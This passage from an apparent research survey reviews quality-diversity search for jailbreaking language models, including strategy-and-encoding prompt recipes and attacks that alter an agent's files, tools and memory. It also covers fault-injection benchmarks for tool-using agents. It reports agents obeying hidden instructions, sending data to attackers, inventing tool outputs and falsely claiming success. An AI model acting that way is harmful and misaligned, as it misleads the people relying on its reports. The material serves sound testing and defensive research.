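| GPT-5-Mini | 72.3% | 0 | 0.47 | 213.2 |

Almost every filled cell for Llama-3-8B held an unsafe answer, while those for GPT-OSS-20B held a mix of safe and unsafe answers. GPT-5-Mini had no cell above 0.5, yet its QD-score was higher than GPT-OSS-20B's because the search filled twice as many cells. The paper's text wrongly describes GPT-5-Mini's QD-score as the lowest.

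GPT-5-Mini's scores may also partly reflect the scoring rule, which weights the judges' yes-or-no votes and their confidence ratings equally. If both judges vote "safe", the votes add nothing and the score can't exceed 0.5. The model's peak was exactly 0.50 with every search method, including random prompts. An average of 0.47 therefore needn't mean that its answers were moderately harmful.

The MAP-Elites archive didn't always fill the most cells in the grid. PAIR, a method in which one model repeatedly refines a prompt, filled 61.4% of the grid for Llama-3-8B, almost as much as MAP-Elites. For GPT-OSS-20B, PAIR filled 63.2% and MAP-Elites only 36.3%, but MAP-Elites found twice as many unsafe cells (146 against 73). Not all the baseline figures are reliable. One method is reported to have found 173 unsafe cells on Llama-3-8B, even though it filled only 45 cells (7.2% of the grid).

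Chance can also account for much of the difference between models. In a smaller experiment with three runs per model, the search found an average of 146 unsafe cells for Mistral Large 3, with a standard deviation of 77, and 85 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a standard deviation of only 1.2. A single map of Mistral Large 3 would therefore be poor evidence that it was the more vulnerable model.

### Evolving named strategies

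In *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety*, Mitra (2026) stores a short recipe instead of a finished prompt. The recipe names a strategy, an encoding and a few other parts, which a program assembles into a prompt. Mutation swaps one named part for another. The grid has six strategies, six encodings and six ranges of prompt length, for 216 cells. The program can determine an item's cell from the recipe and the finished prompt, without needing a judge to guess it.

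The search filled 36 cells, or 16.7% of the grid, and stopped filling new ones after about 20 of its 30 generations. Some of the empty cells may be impossible to fill, because every prompt contains the same placeholder request and a prompt's length depends largely on its strategy and encoding. If so, the low coverage comes from how the grid is defined and doesn't mean the search failed.

The scoring was much cruder. A program looked for refusal phrases and classed each answer as a refusal, ambiguous or compliant. Mitra checked 50 answers by hand and estimated that about 12% of the classifications were wrong. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best attack for every strategy scored 0.4, the value for an ambiguous answer, so the search could not rank these attacks by how promising they were.

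### When a judge is wrong

The archives differ in how they decide an item's cell and its score.

| Archive | Source of the cell | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | Instruction to the mutator | Model compares two answers |
| RainbowPlus | Instruction to the mutator | Model rates one answer |
| T-MAP | Instruction to the mutator | Model rates a run, then compares runs |
| Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming | Models label the prompt and answer | Model rates one answer |
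| Manifold of Failure | Model rates the prompt | Two models rate the answer |
| Named strategies | Recipe and prompt length | Program looks for refusal phrases |

Scoring mistakes accumulate in the same way as lucky rollouts. Suppose, for illustration, that a target never gives an unsafe answer, but the judge wrongly calls 2% of its answers unsafe. If 24 prompts compete for each cell, the chance that at least one gets a false alarm is 1 − 0.98²⁴, so about 38% of the cells would show vulnerabilities that don't exist. The real error rate can be much lower. None of the 15,000 rounds on GPT-5-Mini produced a stored score above 0.5, so false alarms must have been very rare there.

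Putting prompts in the wrong cells makes an archive look more varied than it is. The cells in *Manifold of Failure* are only 0.04 wide on each axis, so a rating that changes by 0.1 moves a prompt two or three cells. Several rewordings of one prompt could fill a whole group of neighbouring cells because the model rated them slightly differently. The map would then look smooth, and a reader might take this as evidence of a broad weakness in the target.

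A prompt's cell and score can also both be wrong when the same model assigns them. In Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming, Llama Guard supplies both the risk category and the harm score. If it misclassifies a harmless answer as serious fraud, the prompt enters the fraud cell with a high score and may replace a real attack. If it can't detect some kind of harm, the corresponding cells stay empty or weak, and the target looks safe there even if it isn't. Relabelling the final archive with another model can expose misfiled prompts, but it can't recover attacks the search discarded.

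Replacing the judge with a similarity measure doesn't avoid the problem. Shelar and Desell found that embeddings and an implication model grouped the same 3,139 prompts differently, even after they adjusted the implication model to link as many pairs as the embeddings did.

### Archiving changes to the environment

*OpenART Arena* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a fault archive because it keeps the user's task fixed and lets an attacker alter what the agent sees, including its files, tools and memory. The search maintains a quality-diversity population of these attacks, assigning each set of changes to a cell according to features such as which part of the environment it alters. However, the attacker tries to lead the agent into unsafe actions, whereas a fault archive would collect tool failures and check whether the agent still completed its task correctly.

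The system records both the changes the attacker proposed and those that took effect, because an adapter blocks any that the agent's software doesn't allow. The distinction would matter for faults too. If the adversary proposes a wrong total on the third call but the agent makes only two calls, the fault never happens, and a failure in that run shouldn't count towards the fault's cell.

A fixed program, not a language model, decides whether the agent acted unsafely. Before using a scenario, Chen and colleagues test its program on known safe and unsafe outcomes. In a human audit, 99.3% of the sampled programs were correct. The attacks succeeded in 85.0% of cases across 75 combinations of agent and model. That figure is for the whole search, so it doesn't measure the archive's contribution.

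## Axes that describe the fault

Most red-teaming archives sort prompts by type of harm and style of attack, but these features poorly describe faults such as a tool timing out or returning the wrong total. The settings of a fault injector are better candidates for axes. The injector built by Iannillo and colleagues has separate settings for what goes wrong, how long it lasts and which tools it affects. Since the wrapper applies these settings, an archive can take a fault's features directly from them instead of relying on a judge model's estimates.

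Seven features recur in the published work. The table applies them to the refund agent when its order-reading tool returns $89.60 instead of $64.00 on the first call.

| Axis | Possible values | Where to find it in the settings | The wrong total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind | Error, delay, no reply, missing data, wrong data | Name of the fault operation | Wrong data |
| Visibility | Explicit, silent | Whether the injected response contains an error | Silent |
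| Tool and channel | Each tool; its request, response or description | Target of the fault | Order-reading tool, response |
| Moment | Early, middle, late | Number of the affected call, compared with the calls in a clean run | Second call of three |
| Persistence | One call, several calls, every call | Schedule | One call |
| Severity | Ranges of error size or delay | Difference between true and injected response | 40% |
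| Combination | One fault, two or more | Number of active rules | One fault |

An axis is useful only if agents respond differently along it, and the evidence that they do is much stronger for some of these features than for others.

### Visibility

The best-supported axis is visibility: whether the agent receives any sign of an error. A program can check the injected response for an error code or message. Delays need an extra rule, such as counting a delay as visible if the agent's software reports a timeout.

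Kraishan tested six models on 24 multi-step tasks, such as managing files, trading shares and booking travel. Each of the 1,920 trials had either no fault or one of four: a timeout, a missing tool, a renamed parameter that made the tool reject the call, or a corrupted value. The first three produce an error message, but a corrupted value arrives in the normal format with, for example, a number shifted by 20% to 60% or an item missing from a list. A judge model that didn't know whether there had been a fault then read the agent's next message and decided whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

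| What the tool returned | Agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|
| Explicit error | 91.3% |
| Plausible wrong value | 58.8% |
| Correct result | 26.8% |

Agents sometimes report a problem where there is none, so the last row serves as the baseline. Compared with that baseline, an explicit error raised detection by about 64 points and a wrong value by 32. Detection rates for the three explicit faults were within half a point of each other. Timing doesn't explain the gap between explicit errors and wrong values, since timeouts and corrupted values typically occurred at the same step.

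The judge agreed with a human coder on 86% of the 92 trials that both had labelled. An agent that noticed a fault but didn't mention it counted as not noticing. Reasoning versions of the models had a detection rate 9.3 points lower than their standard counterparts. In a further test on two Claude models, detection of wrong values stayed at about 60% when the prompt told them to check every result.

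### Kind of fault

Visibility is a poor predictor of how much a fault affects a run after the agent notices it. In Kraishan's trials, agents noticed timeouts and renamed parameters equally often, but a timeout added about half a step to the run and a renamed parameter added almost two. Only a missing tool clearly changed the final state, which matched that of a clean run 39.9% of the time, while two clean runs matched each other 63.3% of the time. An archive with visibility as its only axis would put all three faults in one cell.

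Mazumder and Lia divide faults more finely, into twelve types. Their system, AgentCheck, groups these into tool execution, data quality and security. They ran ten scenarios of each type on five agents built from four models. The numbers below are passes out of 50.

| Tool execution | Passes | Data quality | Passes | Security | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 43 | Outdated value | 25 | Hidden instruction in the response | 50 |
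| Server error | 47 | Two tools disagree | 26 | Hidden instruction in the tool's description | 46 |
| Permission denied | 44 | Answer to a different question | 23 | Made-up fact | 49 |
| Renamed or missing field | 50 | Empty result, no error | 21 | Instruction to send data to an attacker | 39 |

Agents passed 184 of 200 runs in the first group and 95 of 200 in the second, which fits the difference between explicit and silent faults. But they also passed 184 of 200 runs with security faults, which carry no error message either. This is partly because each fault type has its own pass rule. An agent only has to ignore the instruction to pass a hidden-instruction scenario, but with an outdated value it has to say that the value may be out of date.

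The agents also had different weaknesses within the data-quality group. Llama 3.3 70B handled disagreeing tools in seven of ten scenarios but caught an answer to a different question in only one. GPT-4.1 mini handled three of the first type and six of the second. Ten scenarios per type are too few to be sure of such differences, but if they are real, a single "silent" cell would hide them.

Missing data probably deserves its own value, separate from wrong data. Silent empty results had the lowest pass count in AgentCheck, and *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from damaging messages between cooperating agents. The system had carried on without any immediate sign of trouble in 76% of failed runs where a message lost part of its content, 26% where its content changed, 10% where an old message arrived in place of a new one, and none where the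 final evidence message never arrived.

### Kinds of wrong data

Some kinds of wrong data are easier for an agent to spot than others. In *RITE*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) divided silent errors into seven types and tested six. They recorded nine e-commerce workflows from a company's internal systems and picked 167 values that later steps depended on. They then gave each model the same recorded history up to one of these values, followed by the correct value, a plausible wrong one or an explicit failure, and let it work freely from there. This avoids a common problem in fault testing, where different agents meet the same fault at different points.

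Across ten models, the success rate was 72% to 83% with the correct value, 51% to 56% with an explicit failure, and 28% to 40% with the wrong value. The next table breaks down the wrong values by type. "Success kept" is the success rate with the wrong value divided by the rate with the correct one. The examples are invented for the refund shop.

| Type of error | Example | Noticed | Success kept |
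|---|---|---|---|
| Category too broad or too narrow | "Kitchenware" for "kettles" | 10% | 18% |
| Neighbouring category | "Toasters" for "kettles" | 12% | 29% |
| Number in a neighbouring range | $89.60 for $64.00 | 34% | 30% |
| Similar wording, different meaning | "Refund issued" for "refund requested" | 23% | 38% |
| Wrong attribute of the right item | Wrong delivery method | 27% | 56% |
| Similar but wrong item | Order 4417 for order 4471 | 26% | 61% |

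Agents noticed wrong numbers most often but still lost most of their success to them, so noticing a fault and recovering from it are partly separate. The result for each fault type is based on only 17 to 40 values, all from one company's workflows, so the exact ranking of types may not hold for a refund agent. The spread from 18% to 61% is still large enough to suggest that an adversary limited to wrong numbers would miss more damaging silent faults.

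Their seventh type is an outdated value that used to be correct. The researchers defined it but left it out of the benchmark, because an agent can't recognise an old value without some dated evidence to compare it with. AgentCheck does include outdated values. In one scenario, a question about India's current population returns the 2011 census figure along with its year, and three of the five agents presented that figure as current. A fault archive could also include outdated order totals, provided the agent can see something that shows their date.

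### Tool and channel

The target setting names the affected tool, which is precise but ties the archive to one shop. Zhu and colleagues label their 270 simulated tools more generally, as sources that fetch information, processors that transform it and actions that have an outside effect. Testers could use these labels to compare fault sets for agents with different tools.

The evidence that the tool itself matters is indirect. In experiments by Iannillo and colleagues, faults cut the average score by 19% on a unit-conversion task and by 97% on a task about current trends in video games. An agent can convert units from memory but can't guess live data. These comparisons change the task along with the tool, so they can't separate their effects.

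The channel is the part of the exchange that the wrapper alters. To produce a wrong total, the wrapper alters the tool's response. It could also alter the request, for example by changing order number 4471 to 4417, and the tool would then correctly return somebody else's order. On the refund tool, the same change would refund the wrong customer. Altering a request can therefore change the database, while altering a response affects only what the agent reads.

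Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-FIRE*, inject faults through three channels into systems of several cooperating agents. Their fifteen fault types are:

- In prompts: an ambiguous role, blind trust in another agent, contradictory instructions and vague instructions.
- In agents' plans, reasoning, memory and tool calls: an unworkable plan, lost information, an invented fact, lost memory, an overlong context, the wrong tool, a wrong argument and a badly formatted argument.
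- In the routing of messages: messages that loop back to the sender, repeated messages and messages sent to the wrong agents.

Robustness here means the share of previously solved tasks that the system still solves. For MetaGPT, a team of agents that writes code in a fixed sequence, this share stayed above 93% under all the routing faults, because its software already filters repeated and misdirected messages. The share fell to between 0% and 32% when the injector corrupted the agents' role prompts. The channels carry different kinds of fault, so these numbers don't isolate the effect of the channel.

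Most of these faults alter the agent rather than its environment, so they don't belong in an archive of tool faults. The three tool-call faults fit better, since a wrapper can alter a call in transit. When a call had a wrong or badly formatted argument, MetaGPT and a second system still solved more than 90% of the tasks they had solved without the fault, probably because they tried again after seeing the tool's error messages.

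Some injectors target the language model's replies. AgentChaos' *Evaluate agent robustness before deployment* describes one that intercepts replies on their way back to the agent's software and can damage either the text or the tool calls in them. An archive therefore has to record a fault's location separately from its kind. Otherwise, every tool that can time out would appear to have its own kind of fault. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) makes this separation in a benchmark for diagnosing faults, which injects ten fault types into tool calls, model calls, safety checks and messages between agents, and stores type and location as two labels.

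### The moment in the run

The simplest measure of timing is the position of the affected call in the run. Zhang and colleagues divided their 167 wrong values into early, middle and late ones. Agents noticed 26% of the early values and 12% of the late ones, but completed 31% of tasks after an early error and 40% after a late one. An early error can affect more of the run. However, only 13 of the values were late, and different types of error may have been more common at different stages.

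A fault's position may matter less than what the agent can still do afterwards. Zhou and colleagues dropped a single message at different stages of a run, using three models and three ways of connecting the agents. With DeepSeek V4 Flash and the agents in a simple chain, 72% of runs on website-administration tasks succeeded after a tool result was lost, but none succeeded after losing the evidence that one agent passes to the next at the end.

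The records show that the agent often fetched another tool result after losing one in the middle of a loop. Across the chain and a similar layout, 82 of 110 runs received a later result. Of these, 74 succeeded, while the 28 runs that received no later result all failed. The final evidence, however, was lost after the loop had ended, and no run called a tool again. In a third layout, which sent the evidence by two routes, 94% of runs succeeded despite the same loss.

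For the refund agent, the important boundary is the payment. If the agent sees a wrong total of $89.60 before it sends the refund, it can pay that amount instead of the correct $64.00. If it pays $64.00 and sees $89.60 only when it rereads the order to confirm, it may send a further $25.60. Both faults use the same tool and the same wrong number, but "before payment" and "after payment" describe them better than "early" and "late". The wrapper can determine which label applies by checking whether the refund call has already gone through.

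### Persistence

The injector's schedule determines whether a fault affects one call, several calls or every call from a certain point on. AgentChaos offers four schedules: the first call only, the first three calls, each call with a probability of 30%, and every call.

Zhu and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that persistence matters, because they test it in combination with visibility. They count a recovery when the agent retries after a temporary fault, works around a permanent one, or stops when no workaround exists. The following averages cover nine models, all prompted with a warning that tools might fail.

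| | Retry clears the fault | Fault is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 81% | 38% |
| Silent | 28% | 18% |

Whether a fault is temporary or permanent matters much more when the fault is explicit, partly because agents already do so badly on silent faults that they can't do much worse. Explicit messages, unlike silent faults, also hint at how long the fault will last. Temporary faults have messages such as "Service Temporarily Unavailable", while permanent ones have messages such as "Tool Permanently Removed". An archive that gave both kinds the same vague message would test a harder skill. Agents don't always use the hint. In the case studies of Iannillo and colleagues, agents kept retrying tools that had permanently denied them access, each time with slightly different arguments.

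The effect of a fault's schedule depends on the length of the run. In that experiment, half of the runs with faults made about two tool calls or fewer. A fault set to last three calls is permanent for an agent that makes only two, so the "three calls" and "permanent" settings would fill two cells with the same fault.

### Severity

For a wrong number, severity can be the relative error. The wrong total is off by $25.60 from the correct $64.00, which is a relative error of 40%. For a delay, severity can be the waiting time, and for text, the share of altered words.

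A fault made severe enough can become a different kind of fault. Iannillo and colleagues set their delay to 30 seconds because the connection times out after 60, and a delay past that limit would have meant no reply at all. They produced an incorrect text result by replacing about a third of the words. Replacing nearly all of them would usually have broken the response's format, and the agent's software would have rejected it. The divisions on a severity axis should therefore stop where the fault changes kind.

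Larger errors aren't necessarily more harmful. In *ChaosLLM*, Iannillo's separate workshop paper from 2025, a slightly altered value led to more wrong answers than an obviously garbled one. AgentChaos reports the same pattern for damaged model replies. Agents could often detect and retry crashes and timeouts, but replies cut off at 30% of their length looked valid and caused the largest drop in performance. Neither result isolates the effect of error size, because a garbled value also looks different from a slightly wrong one. Kraishan shifted numbers by 20% to 60% but didn't report detection separately by size. Severity is therefore a plausible axis, but there is little direct evidence for it.

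The size of an error is also a poor guide to its consequences. In one of Zhang and colleagues' workflows, an average viewing time of 64 seconds became 77 seconds, but the decision depended only on whether it exceeded 60, so the error made no difference. A judge model classified 87% of all the wrong values, but only 66% of the numerical ones, as errors that would have changed the result. If the refund agent only had to decide whether an order qualified for free delivery above $50, a total of $89.60 would do no harm. As a second measure of severity, an archive could record whether the correct action changes when the wrong value replaces the right one.

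### Combined faults

An injector can also apply two faults in one run, so another axis is the number of faults, measured by counting the active rules in the injector's settings. AgentChaos reports that compound faults lowered the pass rate by up to 86 percentage points, while persistent faults lowered it by up to 62. The 86-point drop occurred in MapCoder, the most fragile system tested, in which several agents write code in sequence. The project's only single agent with tools lost less than one point on average, although on a different and harder set of tasks.

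The label "compound" is also loose. One of the project's eight compound scenarios combines two faults by delaying a reply and then returning an error, but another only delays the reply. Mazumder and Lia inject one fault at a time and say they didn't test compound faults, so there is little evidence on how much a second fault adds for a tool-using agent.

Combinations matter most when the second fault removes the evidence against the first. The refund agent can detect a wrong order total because the search tool lists the correct one. If the wrapper changes both totals to $89.60 and no item prices are visible, the agent cannot detect the error. Faults that are fair separately can therefore be unfair together, so an archive has to repeat its fairness check for every combination.

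The archive could replay each combined fault with each part removed in turn, so that an adversary can't gain a new cell by adding a harmless delay to its usual wrong total. If the agent fails just as often without the delay, the fault belongs with those that consist only of a wrong total. This takes two extra sets of rollouts for every pair.

### Faults that never fire

All of these axes can come from the injector's settings, but a configured fault may never occur. In Kraishan's study, timeouts fired in 99% of trials and corrupted values in 97%, because they could affect any tool. Missing tools fired in only 71% and renamed parameters in 74%, because those faults fire only when the agent calls one particular tool. Kraishan chose tools that the reference solution uses, but the agent didn't always call them. About 15% of the configured faults never fired, and Kraishan excluded those trials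 from the analysis.

Faults fail to fire for other reasons too. In Iannillo and colleagues' experiment, 55 of the 450 runs with a fault profile received no fault. In 29 of these the agent called no tool, and in the other 26 the injector had drawn an intermittent fault that never switched on. The runs without a fault averaged 6.93 out of 10 and the rest averaged 2.72, so averaging them together makes faults look weaker than they are.

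Suppose a fault on the search tool fires in 71% of rollouts and makes the agent fail in 60% of those. If nothing else causes failures, its failure rate over all rollouts is only 43%, and it could lose its cell in the archive to a weaker fault that always fires. Zhu and colleagues avoid this by calculating recovery only over runs in which the fault occurred. When a task offers several interchangeable tools, they also attach the fault to whichever one the agent calls first, so the agent can't miss the fault by choosing another. Simply dropping the runs without the fault would let the agent's own choices decide which runs remain, so a fault that fires only when the agent is already confused would look stronger than it is.

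Even a fault that fires may not fire when intended. Kraishan set faults to fire from the middle of the conversation onwards, counted in user messages, but 42% fired on the first or second step, while the reference solutions typically needed seven calls. Missing tools and renamed parameters typically fired at step 5 and the other two fault types at step 2, so comparing a missing tool with a timeout, for example, partly compares a later fault with an earlier one.

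The mix of faults that fire can also differ from the mix specified. Iannillo and colleagues gave permanent incorrect outputs 12.5% of the weight in their profile, but these made up 28.9% of the faults that fired. Agents that received plausible results kept calling tools, and each call triggered the fault again. The random draw also picked this fault more often than expected.

Zhou and colleagues found that even a fault's kind can change before it reaches the agent. They disturbed the network under a multi-agent system in 3,600 runs, and the agents saw no symptom that the study tracked in 36% of them. The same fixed delay appeared as a late message in 58% of runs and as a timeout in 42%. A fault configured as a silent delay may therefore reach the agent as an explicit error.

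The archive needs two records for each fault. One holds the settings, and the other uses the wrapper's log to record which call the fault hit, how many times it fired and what the agent received. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a convenient way to do this, in which a run's trace keeps its usual entry for each call and marks the affected entries as faulted.

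The log can differ between rollouts of the same fault, which would move the fault from one cell to another. A reasonable compromise is to take the kind and tool from the settings, and visibility, moment and persistence from the most common outcome in the log. If a fault fires in fewer than, say, half of its rollouts, the archive could leave it out until the adversary finds a more reliable version.

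### One fault, eight taxonomies

The published taxonomies are hard to combine because they classify faults by different features. Eight of them would classify a wrong order total that clears after one call as follows.

| Taxonomy | Class |
|---|---|
| Kraishan | Silent corruption |
| Iannillo and colleagues | Incorrect output, or minor mistake if the error is small |
| Zhu and colleagues | Silent and temporary, with "internal contradiction" as the subtype if the item prices don't add up |
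| Zhang and colleagues | Number in a neighbouring range, or outdated value if the total used to be correct |
| Mazumder and Lia | Disagreeing tools, outdated value or made-up fact |
| Zhou and colleagues | Changed meaning |
| Jia and colleagues | No class for tool responses; a wrong argument if the injector alters the refund call instead |
| AgentChaos | "Stale data", but only if the wrong amount is in the agent's own tool call |

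In AgentCheck, a fault's class depends on facts outside the response. If a tool returns a total of $89.60 and the search tool still shows $64.00, the two tools disagree. If $89.60 was the total before the customer returned an item, the value is outdated. The agent could receive identical text in both cases, so an adversary could fill two cells with one fault by changing only those outside facts.

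The opposite problem also occurs, when one name covers different faults. In Kraishan's tests, when a parameter's name changes, the tool rejects the call with an explicit error. In AgentCheck, the same class also covers a field missing from a response, which may produce no error. Mazumder and Lia use "stale data" to mean an old tool result, while AgentChaos uses it to mean a wrong argument in a tool call. An archive that stores the underlying features instead of class names avoids both problems, and testers can still translate its contents into any of these taxonomies later.

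Some serious faults have no class of their own in any of the eight. The refund tool might make the payment and then report a timeout. The closest class is Zhou and colleagues' one for repeated requests, but it describes what happens after the agent tries again. The tool might also confirm a refund it never made, or refund the kettle but not the toaster and report that it refunded both.

These faults are missing largely because of how the test systems work. Most of them keep the database simple by changing only what the agent reads. Kraishan's corrupted values leave the environment exactly as a successful call would, and Zhang and colleagues disabled every step in their workflows that wrote data. Adding the real outcome as an eighth feature would bring these faults in. For a single refund call, it gives four combinations:

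| | Payment made | No payment made |
|---|---|---|
| Agent sees a confirmation | Normal operation | False confirmation |
| Agent sees an error | Hidden payment | Ordinary failure |

A payment call can return the same error message whether or not the payment went through, so the agent can tell whether a retry is safe only by checking for the payment. A wrapper can produce all four combinations of payment or no payment with success or error message if it controls separately whether to forward the call and what to return. This also requires resetting the test database after every rollout.

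## Axes that describe the agent's response, and the choice of grid

Two faults can have different settings and still teach the agent the same thing. For example, a timeout and a server error have different names and messages, but the agent should usually respond to both by trying again. An archive could avoid this duplication by sorting faults by what they make the agent do. Faults that make the refund agent give up would go in one part of the grid, and faults that make it pay the wrong amount would go in another, regardless of how the adversary produced them.

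### Six responses

Soni (2026), in *ToolFailBench*, labels what models do with tools in 1,000 short tasks from fields such as finance and medicine. In 750 of the tasks the model needs a tool. The tool returns a value that differs from the one the model probably remembers, so the final answer reveals which of the two the model used. A failure on these tasks gets one of three labels:

- Tool-Skip: the model never makes a valid call.
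- Result-Ignore: it calls the tool but doesn't use the data that comes back.
- Output-Fabrication: it calls the tool and adds invented details.

The other 250 tasks need no tool, and a model that calls one anyway gets the label Unnecessary-Tool-Use.

The labels distinguish models that would look equal on a single score. Qwen2.5-7B used tools correctly on 65% of the tasks that needed them, and Llama-3.1-70B on 63%. But Llama ignored the tool's result about twice as often (11% against 5%). It also called a tool on 78% of the tasks that needed none, while Qwen never called a tool on those tasks.

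*TOOLMATH* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses nine labels for failed runs on maths problems that a model solves with chains of small tools. One is Repeated Call, for resending exactly the same request after it has run, and another is Incomplete Execution, for runs that end without an answer. Of the three benchmarks, only *SSCBench* has a class for believing a false result, called adoption. Together, the three cover the main things a fault can make the refund agent do.

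| Response | In the refund task | Closest class |
|---|---|---|
| Skips the tool | Refunds a guessed amount without reading the order | Tool-Skip |
| Ignores the result | Reads a total of $64.00 and refunds something else | Result-Ignore |
| Invents an output | Quotes a refund reference that no tool returned | Output-Fabrication |
| Repeats a call | Sends the same request again and again | Repeated Call |
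| Adopts a false value | Refunds $89.60 | Adoption |
| Stops | Ends the run without a refund | Incomplete Execution |

Some of these responses are mistakes under one fault and correct under another. Repeating a call is pointless in TOOLMATH, where the same request always gets the same answer, but correct after a timeout. Ignoring a result is wrong in ToolFailBench, which treats the tool's value as correct, but right when the tool returns $89.60 and all the other evidence points to $64.00. The definitions of these responses also conflict. When an agent adds up half a file and reports the sum as the full revenue, Kaynar and colleagues count a fabrication, but under Soni's definition the agent has used the returned data faithfully. A response class therefore doesn't show what the agent should learn unless the archive also records the fault.

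An archive also needs to place each fault in a single cell, but real failures often combine several mistakes. Choi and colleagues let their labels overlap for this reason, and the overlap changed with the available tools. Llama 3 8B's wrong tool choices were fairly isolated errors when it had only the right tools, but they came with nearly every other kind of error when it had only irrelevant ones. A tester would need a rule for assigning such runs to a cell, such as using the earliest mistake that affected the outcome.

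### Evidence the agent saw and evidence it missed

An agent can adopt a false value through two different failures. Suppose the order-reading tool returns $89.60 once and the correct $64.00 on every later call, and no other source lists the price. One agent pays $89.60 without rereading the order. Another rereads it, sees $64.00 and still pays $89.60. The first agent has to learn to check the price, and the second has to learn what to do when two readings disagree.

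*SSCBench* separates these cases by comparing two moments in each run. T_E is the moment when enough evidence to refute the fault has appeared in what the agent has read, and T_S is the moment when the agent first uses the affected fact. The evidence is

- in time if T_E < T_S,
- late if T_S < T_E < ∞,
- absent if T_E = ∞, meaning it never appears.

The benchmark includes a fault only if the agent could have found the evidence in time through its normal tools, so "absent" means that the agent either didn't look or looked in the wrong place.

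The most revealing of its four faults is a false confirmation. An airline's booking tool reports that it has changed a reservation when it hasn't, and the agent can discover this by reading the reservation again. Across five models, the agent relied on the false report in 101 of 141 runs. Contrary evidence reached the agent in time in only 17 of those 101 runs, late in 27, and never in 57. The total of 101 therefore doesn't measure how often the models disregard contrary evidence, because in most of those runs they had none.

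Late evidence did change what the agents believed. In 26 of the 27 late cases, the agent no longer endorsed the false report by the end of the run. That helps if the agent only has to correct a statement, but it doesn't reverse a refund the agent has already issued. Of the 17 agents that had the evidence in time and relied on the report anyway, 14 still endorsed it at the end.

A fault's position on this axis depends heavily on the agent, which makes the axis less useful. With the false confirmation, GPT-5.6 Luna had the evidence in time in all 29 of its runs, DeepSeek V4 Pro never had it in 30 runs, and GPT-5.6 Terra usually got it late. Small changes in the set-up matter too. When the researchers removed a cue to reread the reservation, runs with timely evidence fell from 54 of 115 to none. Even with the same model and the same fault, 11 of 89 groups of repeated runs contained more than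 one of the three conditions.

### The judge's share of the label

Most response classes also need a person or a model to read the run and classify it. Kaynar and colleagues had two Claude models sort 216 runs into behaviour categories such as retry loops, drifting from the task and fabrication. The models agreed on 67% of the runs, with a κ of 0.58 (κ measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). When they only had to compare the final answer with the truth and label it correct, fabricated or an honest failure, they agreed on 94% of the same runs (κ = 0.91).

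Agreement also depends on the class. Soni combined a rule-based program with two model judges, and the three agreed best on skipped tools (κ = 0.78), which a rater can mostly identify by checking whether a call appears in the log. They agreed less on fabrications (0.60) and ignored results (0.53), where the rater has to work out which parts of an answer came from the tool.

The *SSCBench* results suggest that the problem is more with the automatic judges than with the categories. Human reviewers agreed almost perfectly on whether an agent had adopted a fault (κ = 0.97). A model judge given a description of the fault and its evidence still marked 16 of 20 agents that resisted the fault as having adopted it. In runs where the agent did adopt the fault, the judge found the exact step where reliance began 49% of the time. In an archive, mistaking resistance for adoption would fill the adoption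 cells with faults that the agent had handled.

Some response features can be measured without a judge. T-MAP's action sequences come directly from the log, as would learned descriptors or a count of repeated calls.

### Training on diagnosed failures

Despite these problems, two systems have used response classes to steer training, with reported gains in both cases. Both systems diagnose the mistakes an agent makes when its tools work, rather than injecting tool faults, and then give the agent more practice on tasks that provoke those mistakes.

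In *SENTINEL*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small open-weight model, on customer-service tasks for an online shop. After every 12 batches of rollouts, a language model reads a sample of failed and successful runs and looks for recurring mistakes. Its prompt includes 12 suggested categories, such as choosing the wrong item, never making a required change, breaking shop policy and asking for too many confirmations. Another step then writes up to ten new tasks that target the mistakes found. For example, if the agent keeps picking the wrong version of a product, the new requests involve several similar products.

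| Training | Success on one attempt | Success on all of three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.4% | 43.2% |
| General tasks | 69.0% | 47.4% |
| Tasks aimed at diagnosed failures | 74.9% | 51.2% |

The contrast was sharper when the model had first learned from example runs, which raised its single-attempt success rate to 74.3%. Further training on general tasks lowered that rate to 68.1%, while further training with SENTINEL raised it to 78.1%. However, the general tasks were written in advance while SENTINEL's appeared during training, so some of the benefit may come from fresh tasks rather than the diagnosis.

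The failures changed as the agent improved. Early on it often left out a required action. Later it tended to choose the right action but take it without asking the customer to confirm. In an archive with response axes, the same tasks would have moved between cells as this happened. Wang, Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can only target failures the agent shows, and suggest adding some designed stress tests for rare cases. Fault-side axes could provide those tests.

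In *Role-Agent* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), one model acts as the agent and also diagnoses the agent's failures. After a failed run, the model names the failure mode and stores the task under it. It then retrieves tasks with similar failure modes and adds them back to the training set. The method also rewards the agent for predicting the results of its actions, so the researchers tested the method with each part removed in turn. The table gives success rates for Qwen2.5-1.5B on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form, and WebShop, a simulated shop.

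| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GiGPO, the strongest baseline | 86.7% | 65.0% |
| Role-Agent without failure diagnosis | 87.5% | 66.9% |
| Role-Agent | 90.9% | 71.9% |

Diagnosis therefore added three to five percentage points. The experiment didn't include a version that replayed failed tasks at random, so we can't tell how much of this gain came from sorting the failures and how much from practising the failed tasks again.

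By the end of training on ALFWorld with a larger model, Role-Agent had recorded 3,931 failures, but its library held only 11 modes. Some of these overlap, such as "repetitive exploration", "navigation loop" and "exhaustive exploration failure". In one example, an agent picked up an alarm clock but never found the desk lamp it needed to examine the clock. The model labelled this "wrong target location", though an exploration mode would fit about as well. ALFWorld is a simple world, but the short list suggests that a useful set of lessons may number about a dozen, even when there are thousands of failures.

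### What a good axis has to do

Axes that describe the fault are easier to control than axes that describe the response. Kraishan ran the tools' code directly, so he could choose the step at which a fault would become active, whatever model was using the tools. The same settings still describe the same fault after the agent changes, but the response may differ. When Mazumder and Lia denied permission to different agents, DeepSeek investigated for several steps and then reported the problem, while a weaker agent claimed to have succeeded.

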